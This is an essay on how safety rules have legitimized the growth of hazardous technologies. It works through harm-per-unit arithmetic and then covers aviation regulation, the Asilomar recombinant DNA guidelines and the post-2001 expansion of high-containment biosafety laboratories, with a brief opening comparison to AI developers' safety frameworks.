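# Historical safety regimes that legitimized the expansion of hazardous technologies

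## What it means for a safety regime to legitimize expansion

Governments, professions and companies write safety rules to limit the harm from dangerous activities. These rules can also lead to more of the activity, because people who would have opposed it, refused to pay for it or voted to ban it may accept it once the rules exist. This happened in different ways in six cases: the splicing of genes between organisms (recombinant DNA), the building of laboratories for the most dangerous germs, experiments that give viruses new abilities (gain-of-function research), nuclear power, filter and low-tar cigarettes, and hydrogen bombs and their tests. The safety frameworks that AI developers now publish for their most capable models may have the same effect.

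A *safety regime* is the set of rules, standards, reviews and bodies that govern a hazardous activity, whether required by law or adopted voluntarily by the participants. To *legitimize* an activity is to make it acceptable to those who could otherwise stop or restrict it. These may be legislators, a town council, a funding agency, insurers, or customers, who can stop buying. The word implies no blame, since some activities deserve acceptance, and part of the growth that safety regimes have made possible was harmless or plainly good.

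An *enabling regime* results in more of the activity than there would have been without it, and a *constraining regime* results in less. Both definitions compare what happened with what would have happened without the regime, not the level of activity before and after it. Suppose an industry has 100 plants when the rules take effect and 300 plants twenty years later. If it would have reached 500 plants without the rules, the regime was constraining, even though the industry tripled. If public opposition would have held the industry at 150, the same rules were enabling. Nobody observes the 500 or the 150, so the evidence for either label is always indirect. The label also depends on what would have existed in place of the rules, since the same regime can be constraining compared with no rules and enabling compared with a ban.

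### Harm per unit and total harm

Whether an enabling regime does damage depends on a simple product:

total harm = units of activity × harm per unit

The unit may be a flight, a cigarette, an experiment or a year of running a reactor. A hypothetical activity has 1,000 units a year and 0.01 deaths per unit, so it causes ten deaths a year. New rules then cut the deaths per unit tenfold.

| Situation | Units a year | Deaths per unit | Deaths a year |
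|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rules | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 |
| With the rules, twentyfold growth | 20,000 | 0.001 | 20 |
| With the rules, fivefold growth | 5,000 | 0.001 | 5 |
| Without the rules, fourfold growth | 4,000 | 0.01 | 40 |

If each unit of an activity becomes ten times safer, total deaths still double when the activity grows twentyfold, but halve when it grows fivefold. Total harm rises whenever the activity grows by a larger factor than harm per unit falls.

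An enabling regime can leave people better off than they would have been without it, even if total harm rises. Suppose that without the rules, the activity would have grown fourfold at the old level of danger, and deaths would have risen from ten a year to forty. With the rules, the industry is five times as large as it would otherwise have been, and deaths rise only to twenty a year.

A *per-unit standard* limits the risk of each laboratory, reactor, cigarette or test, but not their number. In the example, a limit of 0.001 deaths per unit allows 5,000 units, 20,000 or a million. An *aggregate limit* caps the total amount of the activity or its total harm. A cap of ten deaths a year would stop growth at 10,000 units until safety improved further. Per-unit standards are much easier to run because an inspector can pass or fail one aircraft without knowing about any other. Under an aggregate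 limit, somebody has to divide the total among competitors who all want more of it.

The difference matters most when the harm is a rare disaster. If each unit has a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster in a given year, 100 units will produce about one disaster per century, while 2,000 units that meet the same standard will produce one about every five years.

### Three effects that resemble legitimation

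Showing that a safety regime legitimized expansion requires identifying people who had the power to stop the activity or deny it resources, and finding some evidence that the regime changed what they did. Growth under regulation is not enough. Lawmakers often turn to an industry because it is already growing, so rules and growth tend to appear together even where demand, cheaper technology or subsidies caused all the growth.

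Deception also wins acceptance, by giving people a false belief about the harm per unit. Legitimation doesn't require a false belief, since the rules may work exactly as described and the public may accept the activity for that reason. A rough test is whether the people who accepted the activity would still have done so if they had seen accurate figures. Deception and legitimation can overlap, as they did with cigarettes.

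People most often confuse legitimation with risk compensation, which means taking more risk because one feels protected. Economists call this the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued that people in safer cars would drive more dangerously. The evidence is divided. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation among drivers, but the engineering gains from safety devices appeared to far outweigh it, a result quite different from Peltzman's. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, looked at which drivers acquired airbags and antilock brakes and found that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggest that drivers traded the added safety for faster trips.

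Research outside driving is no more settled. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers on whether masks led people to drop other precautions and found no consistent evidence either way. In most of the laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone in a mask, but in five of the six field experiments they kept the same distance or more.

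In the product above, risk compensation pushes harm per unit back up when existing users take more risks, while legitimation raises the number of units when people who could have said no accept the technology. A regime can have either effect without the other, so a finding that drivers do not compensate for safer cars does not show whether those cars made mass motoring more acceptable.

### Commercial aviation as a test of the definition

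Few people would call aviation safety rules a mistake, which makes them a good check on whether "enabling" works as a neutral term.

In the early 1920s the United States had no federal rules for civil flying. Touring stunt pilots flew irregularly maintained war-surplus aircraft, and Johnson (2011), in *Taking Off*, describes frequent crashes that killed or injured pilots, passengers and people on the ground. By the mid-1920s many towns had begun to ban flying circuses. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, writes that the young airlines faced public skepticism and had no liability insurance.

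The industry responded by asking for regulation. In 1921 more than fifty representatives of airlines, manufacturers and pilots petitioned the President for federal leadership. According to Johnson, manufacturers hoped airworthiness certificates would weed out unsafe designs and build trust in the aircraft that passed. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, wanted safety rules to keep civil aviation from "getting into bad repute because of its development as a stunt". He called aviation "the only industry that favors having itself regulated by the federal government". Downs considers that remark not quite accurate, but the industry did lobby for regulation.

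President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926. According to the FAA (the US Federal Aviation Administration), industry leaders had urged him to do so because they believed the airplane could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action. The Act made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for fostering air commerce as well as for licensing pilots and certifying aircraft. The first regulations followed on December 31, 1926. According to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, the FAA's biography of the official who issued them, they required licenses for aircraft in interstate commerce and for their pilots and mechanics. They also allowed operators who applied on time to keep flying as before until July 1927 while officials processed the applications. These were per-unit standards, which each aircraft and pilot had to meet, and they did not limit how many could qualify.

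It is hard to say how much of the later growth came from the rules. Airlines in the 1920s could not make a profit from passengers alone, and the Contract Air Mail Act of 1925 had already given them a steadier income from carrying mail. Public works agencies built almost five hundred airports in the 1930s. Johnson also credits the Post Office's own mail flights with building public confidence before any federal safety rules existed. Those flights were reliable but dangerous, and only eight of the first forty pilots were alive eight years later. The safety rules did not end the fear of flying either, and *Reader's Digest* ran an article titled "Flying is Still Dangerous" in 1934. The lobbying is good evidence that people with money at stake expected safety rules to bring growth, but it cannot show how much growth the rules brought. It is reasonable to conclude that regulation was one of several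 causes, and probably a necessary one for an industry that had to persuade the public to fly.

About nine million passengers flew in 1945. In 2025 nearly five billion did, on 38 million flights, according to ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. Flying also became far safer over those decades. Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety*, citing Boeing data, reports that fatal accidents of commercial jets fell from more than 35 per million departures in 1959 to fewer than five in 1969. According to ScienceAlert, the MIT professor Arnold Barnett and a co-author put the risk at one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. Rules were not the only cause of this improvement, since turbine engines and radar, which came out of wartime research, also helped.

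Total deaths rose and then fell. Fox News, reporting the airline industry's figures, gave 428 deaths for 2004 and an almost identical toll for 1945, when traffic was one two-hundredth as large. The worst year was in between, in 1972, when 2,373 people died in airliner crashes, according to Flight Safety Australia's *The year of flying dangerously*. Until then traffic had grown faster than safety had improved, as in the twentyfold row of the table. Later, safety improved faster than traffic grew. Paul Hayes, of the aviation data company Cirium, puts passenger deaths at roughly 1,000 a year before 2000, 680 in the 2000s, 304 in the 2010s and 137 in the five years to 2024. Those last five years include the pandemic, when far fewer people flew, but deaths had been falling well before it.

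Accident figures for a single year can mislead. According to ICAO, the rate of fatal accidents fell by 60 percent in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, defines accidents differently and counted 394 deaths on board, against a five-year average of 198. It also publishes fatality risk, which weights each accident by the share of people on board who died, so a crash with no survivors counts as one whatever the size of the aircraft. Fatality risk was 0.17 per million flights in 2025, compared with an average of 0.12 for 2021–25.

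Aviation safety rules were very likely an enabling regime, and for some decades total crash deaths grew under them. Today the world has more than five hundred times as many air passengers as in 1945 and, in most years, fewer crash deaths. A count that included harm from carbon dioxide would look worse, since an airworthiness certificate makes a flight safer for the people on board but does not limit its emissions.

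### Three questions for each case

As aviation shows, knowing that a regime was "enabling" is very little help in judging whether it was a good one. That judgment depends mostly on three further questions.

1. **Did the regime cause the growth?** The best evidence is a record of particular people (voters, funders, insurers, officials) who dropped their opposition because of the rules. Growth that began before the rules, or that was just as fast in places without them, counts against. For aviation the answer is "in part".

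2. **Did total harm rise?** This needs a count of the activity as well as its risk per unit, over a period long enough to include the rare bad years. It also needs two comparisons, one with the time before the rules and one with the likely course of events without them. Deaths in aviation rose and then fell below their starting level. What they would have been with no regulation is unknown.

3. **Was a stricter option displaced?** A safety regime can take the place of a ban, a halt or an aggregate limit that people with the power to impose it were seriously considering. In aviation the federal rules headed off a patchwork of state laws, which a government research committee had warned in 1921 would hamper the industry. Some of those laws might have been tighter, but nobody with the power to do it was about to close commercial aviation down. Where a halt was a real possibility, or already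 in force, the regime has more to answer for, because its costs then include all the harm that the halt would have prevented.

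## Conditional permission: the Asilomar guidelines on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 eleven biologists asked scientists around the world to stop certain gene-splicing experiments. Seven months later a conference of about 150 of their colleagues voted to resume work under safety rules. Such rules are a *conditional permission*, which ends a halt by letting work resume if the people doing it take stated precautions. A *moratorium* is only the halt and leaves open what comes after it. A *ban* forbids the activity with no plan to allow it again. The 1975 rules allowed biologists to do more than they could during the halt, but less than they could before 1974.

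Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of genetic material from different organisms into one molecule. Inside a bacterium, the molecule multiplies as the bacterium does, and the bacterium may also make the protein that the foreign gene encodes.

### From the first alarm to the guidelines

Concern about recombinant DNA began with a single planned experiment. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course about a plan to put genes from SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, one of her instructors, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) is the fullest insider's account of what followed. Donald Fredrickson issued the guidelines as director of the US National Institutes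 of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research.

The technique soon became much easier. In June 1973, at a conference in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that cuts DNA so that pieces from different sources stick together. "Now we can combine any DNA," somebody called out. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee on the hazards. They also voted, by a narrow majority, to publish the request, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a study for Congress. The Academy put Berg in charge of the committee.

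Berg's committee met for one day in April 1974 and published its conclusions in July. It asked scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making ability that they did not already have. The second would link DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The committee asked scientists who wanted to put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria to "carefully weigh" the work, but did not ask them to stop. It also asked NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that scientists everywhere kept to the moratorium, even though some disagreed with it.

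The meeting was held at the Asilomar conference center in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. Berg chose the participants, about 90 from the United States and 60 from other countries. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, opened by telling them that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. They nearly failed to agree. One panel proposed an elaborate classification of experiments, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 call for a halt, demanded that the halt end without any such classification. Another panel had to guess at dangers that only the postponed experiments could measure.

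Two things broke the deadlock. Sydney Brenner, a British-based molecular biologist, promoted using microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which gave researchers a way to resume work without waiting for expensive buildings. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described the lawsuits that might follow an accident and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up writing the rules. Fredrickson recalls that this made the scientists more determined to finish writing the rules themselves.

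On the last morning, Brenner asked for a vote on one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority agreed. Only four or five people, including Watson, opposed the organizers' full statement. The next day, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

Turning the Asilomar recommendations into permanent guidelines took another sixteen months. In August 1975, 48 biologists complained in a petition that the NIH committee's draft fell well below the Asilomar standard, and the committee tightened it. Critics pointed out that some committee members did this research themselves and that NIH existed to promote biomedical research, not to restrain it. NIH director Donald Fredrickson held public hearings in February 1976 and issued the guidelines on June 23. According to the National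 Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, he did not wait for NIH to complete an environmental impact statement because he thought it most urgent to let the research proceed. The final statement, which was supposed to inform his decision, came out in October 1977, more than a year after the guidelines.

### How the guidelines matched precautions to experiments

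The guidelines assigned each class of permitted experiment a level of physical containment, to stop organisms from escaping, and a level of biological containment, to stop them from surviving if they did. The physical levels, P1 to P4, resemble the four biosafety levels that laboratories use today. The Office of Technology Assessment described the scheme as it stood in 1981.

| Level | What it required |
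|---|---|
| P1 | Good laboratory practice, trained staff, decontaminated waste |
| P2 | Also warning signs, no public access and a steam sterilizer in the building |
| P3 | Also air pressure below that of the surroundings, so that air flows inward, and ventilated safety cabinets |
| P4 | Also air locks, decontamination of all outgoing air, sealed glove boxes and a shower room |
| HV1 | A weakened microbe, usually the laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12 |
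| HV2 | A strain engineered to die in ultraviolet light or detergent, or without certain uncommon chemicals |
| HV3 | A still safer organism, which nobody had yet developed |

Physical containment reduced the chance that bacteria would escape, and biological containment reduced the chance that escaped bacteria would survive. If bacteria escaped in one experiment in 1,000, and survived in one escape in 1,000, they would escape and survive in only one experiment in a million, provided the two failures were independent. Researchers could therefore use a less secure laboratory if they worked with bacteria less able to survive outside it.

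The hard part was deciding which experiments belonged in which class of hazard. At Asilomar, a panel put "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher inserts unsorted fragments of an animal's whole genome, in the highest class. Its members were most suspicious of mammalian DNA because they thought it was more likely to carry something that infects humans. They had almost no measurements to guide them, and Fredrickson calls the way they matched precautions to hazards arbitrary.

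As of 1981, the guidelines still barred researchers from using DNA from certain dangerous pathogens, cloning genes for toxins that poison vertebrates, creating certain plant pathogens, transferring drug resistance to disease-causing microbes, and deliberately releasing engineered organisms into the environment. Researchers also could not grow more than ten liters of culture without showing that the inserted DNA was well understood and free of harmful sequences. They could apply for exceptions to all of these prohibitions.

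The NIH guidelines set per-unit standards, in the sense used for aviation, and did not limit how many laboratories could do the work or how many experiments they could run. NIH enforced the standards by threatening to withdraw its funding from an offending project, or from all of an institution's projects.

The guidelines blocked some research. In 1976 a local biosafety committee and an NIH office had to review every permitted experiment before it began. One applicant proposed to take DNA from a species that makes a potent nerve poison but did not mention the poison. A member of the NIH advisory committee knew the species, and the committee turned the application down. European groups gained about a year on their American rivals in cloning the hepatitis B virus because the guidelines prohibited the work in the United States.

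Compliance is harder to judge. A science writer who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 reported that among the young researchers it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". By 1981 NIH knew of three violations, none of which threatened health. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this could mean either that the system worked or that violations went unreported.

### Cambridge and Congress

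In Cambridge, Massachusetts, people who could have stopped the research let it go ahead under the rules. Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory there, and a dispute over it broke out on the day Fredrickson issued the guidelines. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history written for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, describes a hearing that ran until one in the morning, before a mayor who had warned of incurable diseases and monsters. Two weeks later the city council imposed a three-month moratorium and set up a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist.

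The board visited laboratories at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. On its advice, Cambridge became the first American city to legislate on recombinant DNA, in effect writing the NIH guidelines into local law. The council, which had earlier halted the work, now allowed it under those rules. Without the guidelines, the board might have devised its own rules, but it would have had to start from scratch, with no federal agency to vouch for them.

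The evidence from Congress is more mixed. By 1978, members had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. Other bills went further, and some would have imposed a total moratorium until the risks had been assessed, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress. Two major bills got through committee, but none reached the floor of either house. A narrower bill in 1980, which would only have required companies and others outside the guidelines to notify the government of their work, got no further.

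The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons why the bills of 1977 and 1978 failed: NIH had widened the membership and duties of its advisory committee, scientists had come to believe that the risks were smaller than they had feared, and they had lobbied hard. Berg, one of the opponents, told Congress that controls on the content and methods of research would stifle creativity. He also wrote to a California legislator that he was "unalterably opposed" to the intent of a state bill that would have made permanent a set of guidelines at least as strict as NIH's.

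In June 1978, Kennedy and five other senators wrote to Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, conceding that legislation would probably not pass and urging him to improve the existing system with the powers he already had. The guidelines made legislation much easier to abandon because they already provided a working substitute. But they were only one of several reasons it failed, and the change in scientific opinion may have mattered more.

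### How the rules loosened

Fredrickson writes that NIH did not substantially relax the Asilomar terms until the end of 1978. After that it relaxed them quickly.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | NIH exempted some kinds of experiment and lowered the containment levels for almost all others |
| January 1980 | It allowed most work with *E. coli* K-12, the host in about 80 percent of studies, at the lowest levels |
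| November 1980 | It lowered the levels for further hosts and ended federal registration and review for about 97 percent of permitted experiments |
| July 1981 | It exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts from the guidelines |
| April 1982 | It kept the remaining rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, after its advisory committee had considered making them voluntary |

By early 1981, researchers could do about 85 percent of permitted experiments at the lowest physical and biological containment levels. By 2015, according to Grace, the guidelines placed few constraints on the research.

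New evidence drove at least some of this. The most telling evidence came from Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama. In 1974 he had sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop his own experiments and arguing for tighter restrictions than Berg's committee had proposed. After testing *E. coli* K-12, he told NIH that it posed no danger to humans as a host for recombinant DNA. In June 1977 infectious disease specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the alleged hazards were unsubstantiated. Other experiments showed that genes sometimes move between simple and complex organisms in nature, so the technique was less novel than biologists had assumed.

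Scientists who opposed the bills circulated these findings as widely as they could, some still in draft. Their interest in the result is a reason to treat the findings with caution, but Curtiss had started on the other side, and his change of mind is hard to attribute to convenience.

The public gained a larger role as the rules became weaker. From December 1978, a fifth of each local committee had to represent the general public and have no tie to the institution. Califano also added 14 members to the NIH advisory committee, six of whom were not biologists, but the enlarged committee had less and less to decide. It considered a proposal from Baltimore and Allan Campbell, who had both been at Asilomar, to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group rejected the idea, and in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for the mandatory version.

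### The companies outside the rules

The obvious measure of growth is a yearly count of NIH-funded projects before and after 1976, but such counts became harder when NIH loosened its rules. In November 1980 it stopped registering most experiments, so it no longer had a central record of them. The growth is still clear from other evidence. In July 1974 Berg's committee could summarize a year's progress with a few examples, such as the insertion of toad DNA into *E. coli*. Seven years later the Office of Technology Assessment devoted much of a long study to uses of genetic technologies in the drug, chemical and food industries.

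Commercial work began before the scientists had agreed on any rules. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, shows that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and that Berg already knew of the plan. Boyer founded Genentech in 1976, and the company cloned an artificial gene for human insulin. A rival team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the containment rules while competing to clone the insulin gene. Stanford had argued that a patent would help it control the technology and keep it safe, but Yi finds little evidence in the insulin race that anyone controlled it effectively.

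The guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money for this research, but most of these companies decided to comply. The Office of Technology Assessment thought they did so because a court would probably treat the guidelines as the standard of care if somebody sued, and because cooperation helped prevent legislation. By September 1979 the NIH advisory committee was reviewing companies' applications to grow engineered organisms in volumes above ten liters, and NIH approved cultures of up to 750 liters. The committee had no expert in industrial fermentation until January 1981 and could not punish a company that ignored its advice.

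In May 1979 the committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, in favor of making the rules compulsory for everyone, but Califano kept them voluntary for industry. A year later the lawyer Patricia King told her fellow members that voluntary compliance was "the worst of all possible worlds", because they were giving a stamp of approval without any authority. A company could tell its neighbors and investors that a federal committee had reviewed its project, even though the committee could do almost nothing about what the company did next.

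### Two readings of Asilomar

Berg and others who led the Asilomar process regard it as a case of scientists governing themselves well. They gave up work they wanted to do, in a highly competitive field, before anyone had been hurt. Baltimore set aside his own polio research using recombinant DNA. The organizers asked for continuous review so that others could tighten or loosen the rules as knowledge improved, and NIH loosened them when the evidence supported it.

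The accident record supports this reading. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment knew of no harmful organism created by these methods, and in 1991 Fredrickson wrote that none of the hazards discussed at Asilomar had appeared. Laboratory habits improved too. Before the controversy, researchers commonly handled viruses on open benches and moved cultures by sucking them into a glass tube, with a cotton plug to protect the mouth. According to Grace, Berg and the geneticist George Church count better physical precautions among Asilomar's most important results.

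Sheldon Krimsky, Susan Wright, Benjamin Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, all scholars of science and politics, argue that a narrow group of specialists defined the problem as laboratory safety, which they were equipped to handle, and left out what the technology was for, who would own it and whether armies would use it. Much of the record supports them. The organizers explicitly excluded social and military questions from the conference, as Grace notes. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter asking for public participation before the halt ended, but the conference never formally discussed it. In *Dealing With Experts*, a critique from the time, the group called for debate on the promised benefits and probable uses of the research as well as its accidental hazards. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, made much the same point when he told the scientists, "This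 group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments."

Berg later gave a motive that fits the critics' account, writing that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology" (quoted in *Trust in Science*, an article on human gene editing). Wright's history of the period, *Molecular Politics*, describes the later relaxations as a dismantling of the NIH controls that left a kind of "quasi-regulation" in place.

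The guidelines' clearest omission is weapons. In June 1982 the NIH advisory committee declined to add a prohibition on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, reasoning that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered it. That was legally reasonable, but it meant that the guidelines never addressed deliberate misuse, only accidents. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, argues that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, would have deepened the discussion at Asilomar. Cobb counts his absence among several that raise doubts about how representative the meeting was.

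Other work from the anniversary year also leans toward the critics. Yi restores the role of commerce in a history that scientists have usually told as one about safety. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a comparison of Germany and the United States, finds that many people saw recombinant DNA as the arrival of the human genetic engineering they had been reading about since the 1960s, although the researchers were not working on that. Containment levels did not address this fear. When Berg appeared on television in 1977, the biologist Ethan Signer told him that the issue was "whether we should do this stuff in the first place".

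The critics are right about the framing, which helps explain why the guidelines worked as permission. Once NIH had tied each experiment to a hazard of escape, opponents who wanted to stop one had to show that something might escape and do harm. The procedure had no place for objections about purpose or ownership. It is less clear that a broader group would have reached a different result. The Cambridge board consisted of ordinary residents, met for months, listened to prominent opponents and still recommended something close to the NIH rules. But its members were judging a laboratory in their own city, which is also mostly a question of safety.

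### Would the work have grown as fast without the guidelines?

If nobody had raised the alarm, the research would almost certainly have grown faster in its first years. By 1973 Berg was getting calls from scientists who wanted the materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment" and had given no thought to the danger. The moratorium, the scarcity of high-containment laboratories and the reviews all slowed the work. Watson came to regard the moratorium as "a silly emotional response".

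The biologists may have helped create the public fear they then had to calm, because recombinant DNA became a national controversy after journalists who had attended Asilomar reported on it. But the fear predated the moratorium. Members of a Harvard team that isolated a single gene in 1969 warned the public about genetic manipulation, and Yi cites a *New York Times* article from that December titled "Playing with Biological Fire". Harvard's plans for a containment laboratory would probably have met some resistance in Cambridge whatever Berg had done.

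The more realistic comparison starts in 1975, when the halt was in force and the public was alert. Without a national set of rules, the likely alternatives were a longer moratorium, a patchwork of city and state restrictions, or a federal licensing law. Each would have slowed American research, so by comparison the guidelines enabled it. Comparing countries cannot settle whether guidelines helped research, because few places with an active research community lacked them. By July 1979, more than 25 countries had their own guidelines or used another country's.

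A fair guess is that the guidelines sped up American laboratories' work by a few years, and that recombinant DNA would be an ordinary tool today even without them. The technique had enormous scientific and commercial appeal, and the evidence that calmed biologists in 1977 would have calmed many legislators as well. But some of that evidence came from experiments with the suspect bacteria, which a total halt would have delayed.

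Bills before Congress included a complete stop, so the guidelines did displace a stricter option that lawmakers could have imposed. Judging by the accident record, that stop would have prevented no known harm and delayed much useful knowledge, but nobody voting in 1975 could have known this. Fredrickson insists that the later absence of accidents should not count in judging the conference. By the same rule, it cannot show that the scientists had good enough grounds to end the halt when they did.

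## Containment levels and the growth of high-containment laboratories

NIH's 1976 guidelines covered only recombinant DNA. Laboratories that handle natural germs, such as anthrax or Ebola, follow a closely related scale of four biosafety levels (BSL-1 to BSL-4). Each level specifies how to build and run a laboratory to keep germs inside and protect workers from infection. Because these standards apply to each laboratory separately, a country with fifty BSL-4 laboratories can meet them as fully as a country with one.

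### Four levels and an advisory manual

Containment levels grew out of concern about laboratory workers who caught the diseases they were studying. In 1949 Sulkin and Pike sent questionnaires to about 5,000 laboratories and identified 1,342 infections and 39 deaths, according to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026). Arnold Wedum, who ran safety at the US Army's biological laboratories, described protective cabinets in 1953 and in 1969 proposed sorting germs into four grades of risk. In 1984 NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the first edition of *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, the manual American laboratories still use.

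The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. The table condenses the description of the levels in GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009).

| Level | Germs | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Not known to consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Standard good practice, a bench and a sink |
| BSL-2 | Cause human disease, mainly through cuts, splashes or swallowing | Also limited access, warning signs, gloves, and safety cabinets for work that splashes |
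| BSL-3 | Can spread through the air and may kill, such as anthrax or tularemia | Also double doors, air that flows inward, and cabinets for all open work |
| BSL-4 | Exotic and life-threatening, such as Ebola or Marburg virus | Also an isolated zone with its own air supply, a shower on exit, and air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets |

The containment level depends on the work as well as the germ. The manual recommends BSL-2 for diagnosing anthrax but BSL-3 for experiments that spray it into the air. "High-containment" usually means BSL-3 and BSL-4.

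The manual is still officially "an advisory document" (GAO, *High Risk Research*, 2026), but Gottron and Shea (2009) explain how it gains force in *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories*, a briefing for Congress. Federal grants and contracts require compliance, and institutions that don't comply can lose their funding. Federal agencies generally build their own laboratories to the manual's specifications. Laboratories that hold *select agents*, the germs and toxins that the government regulates as a severe threat to health or farming, must take the manual into account in their safety plans. A private laboratory with no federal money and no select agents can treat it as a recommendation.

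That may change in part, because NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines with a policy for all biohazards.

### The American build-out after 2001

In the fall of 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to two senators and several journalists. The letters infected 22 people and killed five. Federal health officials concluded that the country had too few high-containment laboratories to develop vaccines and treatments against such attacks, and Congress paid for more. Gottron and Shea cite one estimate that civilian biodefense funding rose from $690 million in 2001 to $5.4 billion in 2008.

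For most of the fifty years before 2007, only two American sites had BSL-4 laboratories. In its 2007 testimony to Congress, *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*, GAO counted 15 laboratories that it knew of: two from before 1990, three from the 1990s and ten from 2001 or later. The ten included one major remodeling and laboratories that agencies and universities were still planning or building. Only seven were operating in June 2009, and GAO expected 13 to be operating once the rest opened.

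BSL-3 laboratories are far more numerous and harder to count. The best figures come from CDC's register of laboratories that hold select agents.

| CDC select agent program | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered BSL-3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 |
| Institutions running them | 150 | 242 |
| People with approved access | 8,335 | 10,365 |
| Inspectors | 25 | 28 |
| Budget | $14.2 million | $12.1 million |

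The tripling in the first row probably overstates the growth in actual work. An institution could register either a single room or a whole suite as one laboratory. Full registration became compulsory only in November 2003, so some of the early increase may come from existing laboratories registering for the first time. The number of approved people, which includes support staff and people at other biosafety levels, grew by only 24 percent. A separate register at the Department of Agriculture hardly changed. But neither register includes BSL-3 laboratories that hold no select agents, and GAO could not find out how many of those there were.

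Oversight came under strain as CDC went from one inspector for every 17 registered BSL-3 laboratories in 2004 to one for every 49 in 2008. Nobody had evaluated how this affected the quality of inspections.

### The missing assessment of total risk

All 12 federal agencies that GAO asked said they were not responsible for tracking all the country's high-containment laboratories and did not know how many there were. An institution registering select agents had to assess the risk of its own laboratories, but no agency had to assess the combined risk of all the country's laboratories. GAO also could not find a projection of how many the country needed.

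In 2009 GAO recommended that the National Security Advisor make one body responsible for determining how many high-containment laboratories were needed, the existing capacity and the aggregate risk. This would have supplied the figures required to set an aggregate limit, though it would not have set one. White House security staff disagreed with the recommendation in 2012, and GAO closed it as not implemented. GAO repeated it in 2023, but as of December 2025 no such body existed. Federal departments have carried out 49 of GAO's 58 recommendations on the safety and security of pathogen research over the past decade, so general neglect of its advice does not explain the failure to create this body.

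Britain had tighter rules. A new high-containment laboratory needed the regulator's consent or a license before it could begin work, so the regulator at least knew which laboratories existed. But licensing also applied a standard to each laboratory individually, and it did not prevent a serious failure in 2007, when foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a damaged wastewater pipe at a high-containment site at Pirbright and caused an outbreak.

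No international register exists. Garbuglia and colleagues (September 2026) report three incompatible counts of the world's BSL-4 laboratories. The largest is 110, in 34 countries, and the World Health Organization's is 43. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) lists 69 in 27 countries, of which 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned. The upward trend is clearer than the total. The Japan Times (2023) compared the 69 with 25 about a decade earlier. The largest count of BSL-3 laboratories is 3,515, in 149 countries, with almost half of the laboratories in the United States.

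### How small risks add up

If each laboratory has the same yearly chance *p* of an incident, and incidents are independent, the chance of at least one incident among *n* laboratories over *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*)

Estimating *p* is difficult because, as Gottron and Shea noted, release rates were not generally available. The best starting point is a raw count of incidents. One study that Garbuglia and colleagues cite found 309 reported infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. That is about 14 a year. Dividing this by roughly 3,600, the number of BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories in the largest counts, gives 0.4 percent per laboratory per year, or one incident per laboratory every 250 years.

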